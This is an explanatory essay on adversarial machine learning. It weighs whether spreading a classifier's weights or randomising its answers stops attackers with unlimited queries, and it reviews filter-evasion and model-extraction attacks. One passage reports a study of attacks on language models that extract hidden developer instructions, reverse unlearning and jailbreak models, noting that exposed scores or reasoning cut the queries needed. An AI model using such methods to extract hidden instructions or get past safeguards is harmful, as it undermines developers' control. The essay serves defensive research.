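# Limits of robustness and randomisation against attackers with unlimited queries

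## What are the two defences, and who is the attacker without a query budget?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers learn their rule from examples with known classes, using a training algorithm that selects the rule with the fewest errors on those examples. This works as long as future inputs resemble the training examples, but spammers, fraudsters and malware writers change their inputs once a filter starts to block them. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies such attacks and the defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, dates the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a simple filter and leave the message readable.

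Defenders have two common ways of making a classifier harder to beat. They can make its decision depend on many properties of the input, so that an attacker has to imitate more of them, or they can add randomness to its answers, so that an attacker who tests it is misled. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argued that neither defence holds against an attacker with enough time and resources to learn everything the classifier's answers reveal.

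### A filter that returns only "accept" or "reject"

Suppose a company runs a filter against phishing, the use of imitation web pages to steal passwords. Anyone can submit a page, and the filter returns "accept" or "reject". It decides using measured properties of the page, called features, which might include the length of the web address or the number of links to other sites. The phishing data that Sethi and colleagues used has 11,055 examples with 46 features each. A page with 46 features is a point in a 46-dimensional space, and training divides that space into a region the filter accepts and a region it rejects. The border between them is the decision boundary. An attacker who knew exactly where it ran could place a malicious page just on the accepting side.

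Biggio and Roli divide what an attacker may know into the training data, the set of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows the parameters and the defence in use, but not the future draws of any random numbers the defence relies on. A black-box attacker has only the answers to queries, though Biggio and Roli point out that even this attacker is never completely ignorant. Someone who attacks a phishing filter knows what the filter is for, can guess what kind of data its developers trained it on, and must have some idea which changes to a page will alter its features, because otherwise the answers would never change and the attacker would learn nothing from them.

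A query, or probe, is an input that an attacker sends to see the system's answer, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker can make. A single answer carries little information, but an attacker can combine many. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) noted in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that even a reply as bare as "Request denied" lets an outsider map the space of acceptable inputs. An attacker who does not know what type of boundary the system uses might need a number of queries proportional to the size of the space, while one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few well-chosen queries.

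Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, give an example from spam filtering. The attacker sends two emails that differ only in the word "Sale". If the filter flags only the email with that word, the attacker learns that the word affects the filter's decision and can respell it so that it looks the same to a reader but different to the filter.

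Their general method, the anchor points attack, has two phases, exploring and exploiting, and starts from a single input that the classifier accepts, such as an email from the attacker's own inbox if the classifier is a spam filter. In the exploring phase, the attacker picks an accepted input, changes its features by random amounts, submits the result and keeps it if it is accepted. The changes get larger as the share of accepted queries rises, so the search ranges more widely when it is succeeding. In the exploiting phase, the attacker takes two of the accepted points, changes each slightly to get *a* and *b*, and mixes them into a new point λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b*, where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The attacker can repeat this without further queries. Sethi and Kantardzic want the resulting attacks to be numerous, worth the queries used to find them, and different from one another,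 because a defender can easily blacklist a single input that is used repeatedly. The 2018 paper uses an extended version of the method.

### Spreading the decision over many features

The first defence grew out of spam filtering. Early filters were often linear, meaning that they added up a weight for each word in a message and rejected the message if the total passed a threshold. A spammer who knew or guessed the weights would change the heaviest words first. According to Biggio and Roli, several researchers responded before 2010 by training linear filters with more even weights, so that the spammer had to alter more words.

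For example, suppose a phishing filter checks for eleven warning signs and rejects any page that scores above 5.5. In a lopsided version, one sign has a weight of 6 and the other ten have 0.5 each. A page with all eleven signs scores 11. If an attacker removes the heavy sign, the score falls to 5 and the page gets in after one change. In an even version, every sign has a weight of 1. The same page still scores 11, but the attacker has to remove six signs to reach 5.

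For the same purpose, Kołcz and Teo proposed in 2009 to weight features inversely to their importance, and Biggio and colleagues studied ensembles, in which many classifiers train on different subsets of the features or examples and their combined output determines the classification. Using an ensemble roughly averages the weights. Sethi and colleagues group these methods as "complex learning". A more specific name is feature-spreading robustness, which means designing a classifier so that an attacker must imitate many features before the classifier accepts a malicious input.

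"Robustness" has since acquired another meaning. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep neural networks could misclassify a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice. Many researchers now call a classifier *f* robust at an input *x* if no small change to *x* alters its decision, that is, if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a distance ε of *x*. This differs from feature spreading, which concerns how many features have to change rather than how far the input moves.

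For linear filters the relation between the two is exact. Suppose the eleven warning signs are measurements on a continuous scale. An attacker who can make a total change of ε, divided among the features, does best by putting all of it on the feature with the largest weight, which shifts the score by 6ε in the lopsided filter and by only ε in the even one. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights, which is 11ε in both filters. Spreading the weights therefore helps against a few large changes but, in this example, not against many small ones. Biggio and Roli describe the general result, due to Xu and colleagues, that for a common type of linear classifier, training against worst-case changes of a given kind is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the weights. Each kind of change has its own matching penalty.

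### Disinformation and random answers

The second defence takes its name from the 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, who used "disinformation" to mean altering the data an attacker sees to keep them from learning the decision boundary. They suggested, for example, convincing the attacker that the system had never trained on a particular kind of intrusion. The apparent gap would act as a honeypot, a deliberate trap, and a sudden rise in that kind of intrusion would reveal the attacker.

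Randomisation was a separate proposal in the same paper, and its original purpose differed from its current one. Barreno and colleagues had in mind an attacker who feeds a system misleading training data to move its decision boundary past a chosen point. Placing the boundary partly at random makes this harder if the attacker gets only imperfect feedback. They also listed randomisation among the defences against attackers who only probe the system. They described all their proposed defences as speculative, warned that randomness would raise the system's own error rate, and wrote that how much of it to use was an open problem.

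A randomised phishing filter could return its real verdict with a probability of 0.8 and the opposite verdict otherwise. It could also draw the verdict according to its own confidence, so that a page which 80 per cent of its component models would accept gets "accept" four times in five. Or the company could train several models on different features and pick one at random for each query. Biggio and Roli use "disinformation" more broadly than the 2006 paper did, to cover randomised outputs, restricted access to the classifier or its training data, and classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer. Their example of a hard-to-reverse-engineer classifier is an ensemble, which Sethi and colleagues count under complex learning, so the two defences overlap.

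Doubts about randomisation predate the 2018 paper. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) considered a filter that returns each verdict with a certain probability. They concluded that this "does not reduce the information available in principle to the attacker" and only makes it more laborious to get. They expected the defence to suit a small number of situations. By their reasoning, it would not stop an attacker willing to do the extra work, which is half of the later claim.

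### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues also classified attacks in three ways, and most later work has kept the scheme. Causative attacks corrupt the training data, while exploratory attacks probe the finished model for weaknesses without affecting training. Integrity attacks get malicious inputs accepted, while availability attacks cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. Targeted attacks concern one particular input or a small set, while indiscriminate attacks can use any input in a broad class. A phisher who probes a filter to get a page accepted is making an exploratory integrity attack. How much the two defences help depends on whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate.

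In a targeted attack, the phisher has one specific page and must get it accepted with few changes. In an indiscriminate attack, any accepted page will do. Barreno and colleagues illustrated the contrast in 2010 with a spammer who either has one message to deliver or tries variations on several campaigns to see which ones get through, and they stressed that attacks can fall anywhere between these extremes. The terms have this older meaning here, but some later papers call an attack "targeted" when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer, such as a detergent bottle classified as a cup, and "indiscriminate" when any wrong answer will do.

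In the invented filter with eleven warning signs, even weights increase the number of changes a targeted attacker needs from one to six. But eleven signs, each present or absent, allow 2,048 combinations, and the lopsided and even filters each accept exactly 1,024 of them. An indiscriminate attacker who submits combinations at random therefore gets past either filter half the time. Sethi and Kantardzic complained that research on probing had concentrated on the targeted case, on the assumption that an attacker gives up once the nearest accepted input is too far from the original. That assumption doesn't apply to an indiscriminate attacker, who has no original to preserve.

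Randomisation also helps the defender more against targeted attacks than against indiscriminate ones. As Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006, a targeted attack depends on how the system classifies one point or a handful, and a small movement of the boundary can change that. An indiscriminate attacker can choose points well inside the accepting region, where such movements don't change the classification.

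The indiscriminate picture has a weakness, however, because a page that has shed every warning sign may no longer steal passwords. Biggio and Roli point out that malicious software has to keep working after it is disguised, and the 2010 paper notes that a heavily disguised spam message may sell less. The anchor points attack produces lists of feature values but doesn't check that a working phishing page with those values exists. Real phishers probably sit somewhere between the two extremes, and the more of the original page they have to keep, the more each extra feature the filter uses hinders them.

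### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle also applies to both defences. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The modern form of his principle holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is because a design that many people use is likely to leak at some point and is expensive to replace, while a new key costs almost nothing.

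For the phishing filter, this means assuming the attacker knows how the filter works. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues treated the learning algorithm as common knowledge for this reason. They accepted that the list of features might stay secret if a system had few installations. They were less sure that training data could be kept secret, since anyone familiar with the problem already knows something about the data.

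Feature spreading passes this test easily, because an attacker who can read every weight still has to remove six warning signs. Randomisation is harder to judge. Biggio and Roli class it as security by obscurity, the practice that Kerckhoffs warned against. The label fits if the protection depends on attackers not realising that the answers are random, because anyone can find that out by submitting the same page several times. It fits less well if the defender assumes that attackers know the whole procedure and lack only the next random draw, which then serves as the key. The comparison with ciphers is still imperfect, because a good cipher protects its key even when the enemy has collected a great many encrypted messages, whereas a filter has to give usable answers to whoever asks, and those answers depend on the boundary that the defender wants to conceal.

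### The claim and its assumptions

Sethi and colleagues argue that both defences build as much information as possible from the training data into the deployed model. Feature spreading then makes this information harder to imitate, and randomisation makes it harder to extract. They conclude that neither defence stops a persistent attacker, who with enough time and resources can discover and use "all the available information". Malicious inputs then get through, and they also come to resemble legitimate inputs so closely that the defender can neither notice them nor retrain the model to exclude them. They support this result with experiments on five datasets. The available information includes only what the model's answers depend on, since no number of queries can reveal the importance of a feature that the model ignores. The argument also depends on four assumptions, which the following questions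 test one by one: the model, or its odds if it is random, stays fixed while the attacker studies it; every query gets an answer that is either truthful or wrong only by chance; the attacker faces no penalty for getting caught; and the number of queries is unlimited.

None of the four safely describes every real system. Sethi and colleagues themselves describe security as a cycle in which defenders detect attacks and retrain, so their model is fixed only between retrainings. Defenders can also withhold feedback. Barreno and colleagues mentioned in 2010 that mail operators suppress bounce messages and block remote images, both of which spammers can use to learn whether a message arrived. They also raised the possibility of deliberately false feedback. Repeating a query can expose random error, but not a false answer that the system gives every time. To detect systematic probing, the 2006 paper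 suggested watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary, though it predicted that an arms race would follow.

The boldest assumption is that the attacker has no query limit. A year earlier, two of the 2018 authors, Sethi and Kantardzic, had given their attacker a fixed budget, reasoning that an attacker can make only so many probes before running out of resources or being detected. An attacker without a budget is a worst case, useful for much the same reason as Kerckhoffs's enemy who knows the system. A defence that withstands unlimited queries will also withstand a hundred, but one that eventually fails may still keep out an attacker who has to stop early.

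## How many queries does it take to learn a classifier?

The number of queries an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants to find out and how much each answer reveals. The simplest case is a filter that uses one feature, scaled from 0 to 1, and rejects any page whose value is above a secret threshold. The attacker first submits a page with the value 0.5. If the filter accepts it, the threshold is higher and the next query is 0.75; if not, the next query is 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that can contain the threshold, so its width is 1/1,024 after 10 queries and about one millionth after 20. This method, called binary search, takes log₂(*G*/η) queries, rounded up, to shrink an interval of width *G* to width η.

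A linear filter over 46 features, the number in the phishing data of Sethi and colleagues, takes longer to learn because the attacker has to find 46 weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe how to find them from yes/no answers alone. The attacker starts with one rejected page and one accepted page, and changes the features of the rejected page one at a time to match the accepted one. After at most 46 queries the filter accepts the page, and the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight. A binary search on that feature then finds a page almost exactly on the decision boundary. The attacker moves this page one unit further into the accepting region and, for each remaining feature, searches for the change that makes the filter reject it again. If a feature has to move by *t* units, its weight is 1/*t* times that of the feature used in the binary search.

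Learning the whole rule takes roughly 460 queries at 10 per feature, plus the few dozen at the start. In the lopsided filter with eleven warning signs, a light sign would have to move 12 units to offset one unit of the heavy sign, compared with one unit in the even filter. The attacker runs one search per sign in both cases, so even weights alone do not make a linear filter much harder to learn. Adding features helps the defender only a little more, because each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of possible pages but adds only one search.

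### When the filter returns a score

Many classifiers return a confidence score along with the verdict, which makes them much easier to copy. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied logistic regression, a common linear classifier that converts its weighted sum into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + β)), where *x* is the list of feature values, *w* the list of weights and β a constant. Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the conversion, since ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + β. Each answer therefore gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and β. A model with 46 features has 47 unknowns, so 47 queries determine it completely, as long as no equation is a linear combination of the others. The attacker can write all 47 queries in advance and send them as one batch.

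On a set of public and artificial datasets, Tramèr and colleagues recovered such models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. When they hid the scores and used Lowd and Meek's method, they needed about 50 times as many, with an average of about 2,050 and a maximum of 5,650. They needed fewer queries with a less exact method, in which they trained their own copy on the answers, chose new queries where the copy was least certain, and retrained it. With 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on over 99 per cent of test inputs.

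Small neural networks, which combine features through layers of simple units, could also be copied, but this took more queries. Copying a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries when it returned scores, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs. When similar networks returned only labels, copying them took 108,200 queries on average, and the copies agreed on about 99 per cent. The attacks also worked over the internet, against models that Tramèr and colleagues had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, another machine-learning service. Copying one Amazon model took 1,485 queries and two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents.

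Rounding the scores protects a model less than withholding them. For one family of models, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but the attack still did far better than one without scores.

These were small models. In *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a critical review with the same title as Lowd and Meek's paper, Miller, Hu and colleagues objected that the number of queries grows with the number of features, which runs to tens or hundreds of thousands for documents and images. They thought copying a deep network on a large task might take orders of magnitude more queries.

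### Getting in without learning the boundary

A phisher only needs to know how to get a page accepted, not every weight in the classifier. In Lowd and Meek's formal version of this problem, the attacker has an ideal input, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch, and every change makes it less valuable to the attacker. The task is to find an accepted input whose loss of value is close to the smallest possible. The number of queries must be polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the numbers involved. If every accepted input is equally good, as it is for an indiscriminate attacker, no queries are needed, because the method assumes that the attacker already has one accepted input. The difficulty therefore lies in targeted attacks.

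For a linear filter with continuous features, an attacker can cross the boundary at the lowest cost by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. After estimating the weights, the attacker needs one more search along that feature to find an accepted input whose cost is arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Yes/no features, such as whether a word appears in a message, are harder because changing one may not be enough to cross the boundary. For these, Lowd and Meek's attacker starts from an accepted message and works back towards the ideal one. The attacker undoes any change that isn't needed for acceptance, and replaces any two changes with a single different one if the filter still accepts the result. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If an accepted message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most helpful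 change would help more than the current message's two least helpful changes combined, so the attacker could still make a swap.

Lowd and Meek tested their method on two linear spam filters with almost 290,000 features, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker had a list of either 1,000 or 23,000 words that it could add to a message or remove from it. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the list, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. Every message the method found used at most 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. But in 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, the attacker never found a first word that flipped the verdict, and the medians exclude these runs. They designed the method to be easy to analyse and expected that an attacker who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

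The results are also relevant to feature spreading. With the long word list, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and used 261,000 queries, while the median attack on the maximum entropy filter changed 10 words and used 119,000. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights. The comparison is not clean because the two filters came from different training algorithms, but it suggests that the filter with fewer large weights was about twice as hard to attack.

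*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can evade a filter without estimating its weights. The result covers any filter whose accepting or rejecting region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This includes linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere. Learning a general convex boundary takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, but evading the filter can take far fewer.

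Suppose the region that the filter rejects is convex, and a page's distance from the attacker's ideal page is the weighted sum of its changes. The pages within distance *C* then form a diamond around the ideal page, with two corners per feature, and each corner changes only one feature. If the filter rejects all 92 corners of a 46-feature diamond, it also rejects everything between them, because the region is convex, so no accepted page is within distance *C*. If the filter accepts a corner, the attacker has a page at distance *C*. Either way, the attacker can continue with a binary search on *C*.

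Nelson and colleagues reduce the number of queries further by following one direction for several steps before checking the others, and by dropping directions that cannot contain the page that evades the classifier with the smallest change. With *D* features and a binary search of *L* steps, their method takes on the order of *L* + √*L*·*D* queries, against *L*·*D* for Lowd and Meek's. For *D* = 46 and *L* = 10, that is about 155 queries against 460, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that any method needs at least as many queries as the larger of *D* and *L* in the worst case, which is 46 here.

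The saving depends on the shape of the region and on how the attacker measures cost. If the accepting region is convex, Nelson and colleagues' general method needs on the order of *D*⁵ queries for *D* features, or about 200 million for 46 features before constants and logarithms. If the rejecting region is convex and the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance, the number of queries can grow exponentially with *D*. Nelson and colleagues also assume that the filter is fixed and has no randomness, and that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, which a real phisher may not be able to do.

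### How few queries could be enough?

Most of these figures describe particular methods, and a better method might need fewer queries. A defender would rather know how many queries any attacker would need, whatever the method. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines such a number. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the distribution of the inputs and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After querying the classifier, the attacker must commit to a plan for altering every input by at most a distance ε. The attack succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker succeed for at least 99 per cent of training sets.

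Their lower bound comes from counting. After *q* yes/no answers, an attacker can have seen one of at most 2^*q* different sequences of answers, and can therefore end up with at most 2^*q* different plans. Suppose that no single plan works against more than a share *s* of the classifiers that training might have produced. Then 2^*q* plans together work against at most a share 2^*q*·*s*. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability 1 − κ therefore needs

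*q* ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/*s*).

Głuch and Urbanke express this in terms of entropy, or unpredictability. The more the decision boundary varies from one training set to another, the smaller *s* is and the more queries the attacker needs. But the protection grows slowly because of the logarithm. Even if no plan worked against more than one classifier in a million, the bound would guarantee only that an attacker needs at least 20 queries to reach a success rate of 99 per cent.

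Some learning algorithms force the attacker to make many more queries. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke proved that, on an artificial task in which the two classes are parallel line segments, attacking this classifier takes a number of queries at least proportional to *m*, the number of training examples. The boundary bends around the individual examples, so knowing one stretch of it reveals almost nothing about the next. The proof requires the attacker to reach a share of the maximum damage that depends on the gap between the segments and is not necessarily one half. On the same task, an attacker can defeat a linear classifier with two binary searches, however many examples it was trained on, because two points determine a line.

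Their other example is a quadratic network, a neural network whose units square their inputs, trained to separate two concentric spheres in *d* dimensions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In earlier experiments with *d* = 500 and spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, such a network had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker who knew the network could make it fail on half of all inputs with changes of about 0.18. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs on the order of *d* queries to find such changes. They prove this only for a simplified model in which the network's errors form a single cap on one sphere, and conjecture it for the full network. An ellipsoid has on the order of *d*² parameters, so they expect about that many queries to be enough.

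As the number of queries goes to infinity, the black-box attacker learns the classifying function exactly and becomes a white-box attacker. A finite lower bound can therefore only delay an attacker who can keep querying, and the defence ultimately depends on how robust the function itself is. The definition measures success against what a fully informed attacker could do. If the linear classifier in the example with two segments runs exactly halfway between them, changes of a tenth of the gap never produce an error, and an attacker with unlimited queries gains nothing.

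### Bits per answer

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a score can carry more. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use this to compare attacks of different kinds. Call the secret *T* and the visible answer *Z*. Their mutual information *I*(*Z*;*T*) is the average number of bits by which one answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the secret. If the secret is one of *K* equally likely possibilities and the attacker may fail with probability at most ε, the number of queries *N* must satisfy

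*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂*K* − 1)/*I*(*Z*;*T*).

The top of the fraction is roughly the number of bits the attacker has to learn, and the bottom is the number of bits per answer.

For the 46-feature filter, suppose each weight can take 1,024 equally likely values. The weights then contain 460 bits of information, and an attacker who tolerates a 1 per cent failure rate needs at least 455 yes/no answers to learn them. Binary search is therefore close to optimal for learning all the weights, and the attack by Nelson and colleagues uses fewer queries only because evading the filter requires less information than learning every weight. A score with five decimal places carries up to about 17 bits, which lowers the minimum to 28 queries. If the filter instead returns only yes/no verdicts and reverses a fifth of them at random, each answer carries at most 0.28 bits and the minimum rises to over 1,600.

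Kaneko and Baldwin more often use a shorter formula, *N* ≥ log₂(1/ε)/*I*(*Z*;*T*), which doesn't hold in general. If the secret is a single yes/no fact and one answer reveals it without error, one query is enough, but for ε = 0.001 the shorter formula gives a minimum of 10. The formula holds when the secret has enough possible values, as a hidden text does.

They tested the inverse relationship on seven language models: OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. Each attack was an attempt to recover a developer's hidden instructions, restore text that the model had been made to forget, or produce a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it is meant to refuse. The first two kinds of attack counted as successful if the recovered text closely matched the original, and a jailbreak counted as successful if an automatic safety classifier flagged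 the model's reply as harmful.

When attacks adapted to the model's replies, doubling the information per answer halved the number of queries needed. This relationship has a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales, and the seven measured slopes lay between −1.03 and −0.97. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request, without using the replies, did not follow this rule, with slopes between −0.32 and 0.26.

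An attacker who saw only the reply needed about a thousand queries. One who also saw the model's numerical scores for each piece of text needed about a hundred, and one who saw its written reasoning needed a few dozen. For jailbreaks, Kaneko and Baldwin say the number of queries falls from thousands to tens when the reasoning or the scores add about half a bit of information per answer. They stopped every attack at 2,000 queries, so "thousands" can mean 2,000 at most.

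The evidence for the inverse relationship is stronger than that for an exact minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the mutual information with methods that tend to underestimate it, and an underestimate makes the calculated minimum too high. The short formula can also fail when the secret is a yes/no fact, as it was in the jailbreak tests.

When the researchers made the models' word choice less random, the answers leaked less information and attacks took more queries. More varied output gave the attacker more information, so randomness in a model's answers doesn't necessarily hide anything.

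### Can an attacker learn everything?

Sethi and colleagues expect a persistent attacker to learn the "available information", which includes only what affects the classifier's answers. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of two ways to train a logistic regression for more than two classes. The two types of model calculate different confidence scores but choose labels by the same rule, so an attacker who sees only labels can never tell which type is in use. The attacker doesn't need to know, because a copy of either type gives the same labels.

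Other facts about a classifier affect its answers only in rare cases. Suppose a linear filter gives three warning signs weights of 6, 10 and 14, gives a fourth a weight of 0.5, and rejects any page that scores above 16. The fourth sign matters only on a page with the first two signs and not the third, where it raises the score from 16 to 16.5. With a threshold of 15 it would never matter, because no combination of the other weights comes close enough. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a yes/no feature such as the fourth sign ever matters in a linear filter is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Their attack on spam filters still works because it doesn't have to answer that question for every feature.

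Attackers face a similar problem with parts of deep networks that rarely change state. Many networks use units that output zero below a threshold and pass their input through above it, and attackers who reconstruct the weights look for inputs at which a unit switches. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), researchers had shown earlier that year that such reconstruction can take only polynomial time even when the attacker sees only labels. But the paper also reports that a single unit that is almost always on can block the attack, and that finding an input at which such a unit switches becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Ignoring the unit leaves an error in the copy. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) includes tests of such an attack on fully connected networks and on a version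 of LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network.

An accepted input can also be too rare to find. Lowd and Meek describe a classifier that accepts only two inputs. An attacker who has one of them can only guess at the other, and with 46 yes/no features there are about 70 trillion combinations to try. A password check works in much the same way, and Miller and colleagues use it as an example of a system that rejects the vast majority of possible inputs. An attacker with unlimited queries would still find the second input, but a real attacker may not be able to make enough queries.

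If one-way functions exist, some classifiers cannot feasibly be learned from queries, even when accepted inputs are common. One-way functions are easy to compute, but no efficient method can reverse them on more than a negligible share of inputs. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. One-way functions can be used to build pseudorandom functions, which use a short secret key to turn each input into an answer. No efficient observer can distinguish these answers from coin tosses, even after choosing the inputs. An attacker with realistic computing power could query a classifier of this kind a billion times and still do no better than chance on the next new input.

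This limit is computational. If the key has 128 bits, a few hundred yes/no answers normally contain enough information to identify it, and an attacker with unlimited computing power, like the one Głuch and Urbanke assume, could find it by trying every key. A real attacker doesn't have the computing power to do that, and more queries would not help.

A function that is hard to learn can still be easy to get past. If a pseudorandom filter accepted half of all pages, an attacker who submitted pages indiscriminately would get one through after about two attempts. The filter would also be useless against phishing, because its decisions would be unrelated to whether a page was malicious. A useful filter has to treat similar pages alike most of the time, which lets an attacker generalise from a limited number of answers.

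## Does forcing the attacker to imitate more features keep it out?

Spreading a linear filter's weights evenly across features barely changes the number of queries an attacker needs to learn them. It does mean that even a spammer who knows every weight must alter more words to get a message accepted. Whether this keeps attackers out depends largely on how freely they can choose the features of what they send.

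### Building a filter that relies on many features

Kołcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, proposed several ways to even out a filter's weights, at the risk of more mistakes on ordinary mail. One method trains several linear classifiers on the same emails, each with a different random subset of the features, and averages their weights. A highly predictive word is missing from some of the subsets, so the classifiers trained on those rely more on weaker words, and averaging shifts weight towards those words. The result is still a single linear rule and runs as fast as before.

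Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built the attack into the training. For each training example, an imaginary opponent deletes up to *K* features by setting them to zero, and training looks for the weights that do best after the most damaging deletions. Their starting point was the support vector machine, a standard method for training linear classifiers. If *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, this method charges each example a penalty of max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x*)), which is zero when the example is on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare. Globerson and Roweis changed the penalty to

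max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x*) + *s*),

where *s* is the sum of the *K* largest contributions that single features make to the correct answer. In the invented phishing filter with eleven warning signs, one deletion takes the worst page from a score of 11 to 5 under the lopsided weights, but only to 10 under the even ones. Training with *K* = 1 therefore pushes towards the even weights.

They tested this on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 terms as features and only 50 emails for training. Their classifier made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine until about 20 terms had been deleted. After that, neither did better than always guessing the more common class. The deletions were random, so a spammer who chose which terms to delete could have reached that point with fewer deletions.

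Ensembles can even out the weights as a side effect. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, compared two standard ways of building them: training each member on a random subset of the features, which is close to Kołcz and Teo's averaging, and bagging, which trains each member on a random draw of the examples. They measured evenness by sorting the *n* weights by size and taking *F*(*k*), the share of the total that belongs to the *k* largest:

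*E* = 2/(*n* − 1) × (*n* − *F*(1) − *F*(2) − … − *F*(*n*)).

*E* is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all weights are equal. It is 0.5 for the lopsided filter with eleven warning signs and 1 for the even one.

The gains varied with the filter and the method. On spam filters with 20,000 words as features, bagging raised *E* from 0.233 to at most 0.274 for a support vector machine and made the filter harder to evade. Random feature subsets gave a slight improvement for logistic regression and none for the support vector machine when the attacker knew the weights. Random subsets worked better than bagging on SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that adds up the results of several hundred tests, nine of which are far more informative than the rest. They raised *E* from 0.147 to as much as 0.434 and made evasion harder, while bagging did little. SpamAssassin's developers had reached 0.601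 by adjusting the weights by hand, but this made the filter slightly worse at detecting ordinary spam.

The same experiments also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the filter's weights. Biggio and colleagues scored each filter on how much spam it caught at low false alarm rates, with 0.1 as the highest possible score. They then counted the word changes needed to lower the logistic regression filters' scores from above 0.099 to 0.08. An attacker who knew the weights needed fewer than 20 changes per message. One with a partly wrong idea of which words mattered needed more than 60, and one who chose among the filter's words with no idea of their importance needed more than 400. Not knowing the weights therefore increased the number of changes more than 20-fold, a much larger effect than the ensembles had, but queries gradually reduce this protection by revealing information about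 the weights.

A one-class model is the extreme case of relying on many features. It trains only on legitimate examples, fits a tight boundary around them and rejects everything outside it. An attacker then has to resemble legitimate inputs in every respect the model measures.

### Ten yes/no features

Sethi and colleagues compare these designs on a toy problem with *N* yes/no features and two training examples. The legitimate example has the value 1 for every feature and the malicious one has the value 0 for every feature, so each feature separates the classes perfectly. The attacker submits random combinations. With *N* = 10 there are 1,024 of them, and four possible rules give these results:

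| The filter accepts an input if | Share of random probes accepted | Chance that an accepted probe is identical to the legitimate example |
|---|---|---|
| one particular feature is 1 | 1/2 | 1/512 |
| more than half of the features are 1 | 386/1,024 | 1/386 |
| all ten features are 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| at least one feature is 1 | 1,023/1,024 | 1/1,023 |

The majority rule represents an ensemble that spreads its decision across features, and the all-features rule represents a one-class model. Sethi and colleagues say the majority rule accepts 1/2 of all feature combinations, which is exact only for an odd number of features. With ten features, 252 of the 1,024 combinations are ties, which a strict majority rule rejects. Either way, a random prober gets past the ensemble nearly as often as past the one-feature rule.

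The all-features rule looks far stronger against random probing, since each extra feature halves the chance that a probe passes. But random probing is a poor attack, and hardly any attacker would need to rely on it, because most can get hold of one accepted input, such as an ordinary email or web page.

Suppose the filter requires certain features to be 1 and ignores the others. The attacker takes the accepted input, changes one feature, submits the result, then restores the feature and moves on to the next. Each rejection identifies a required feature, so the attacker learns the whole rule in ten queries for ten features, or 46 queries for 46. Sethi and Kantardzic's comparison of two emails that differ only in the word "Sale" is the same test for a single feature. Changing one feature at a time doesn't work against the majority rule, because an input with nine ones out of ten still passes.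 The attacker instead starts from ten ones and leaves each change in place. The filter accepts the first four changes and rejects the fifth, which shows that six ones are enough.

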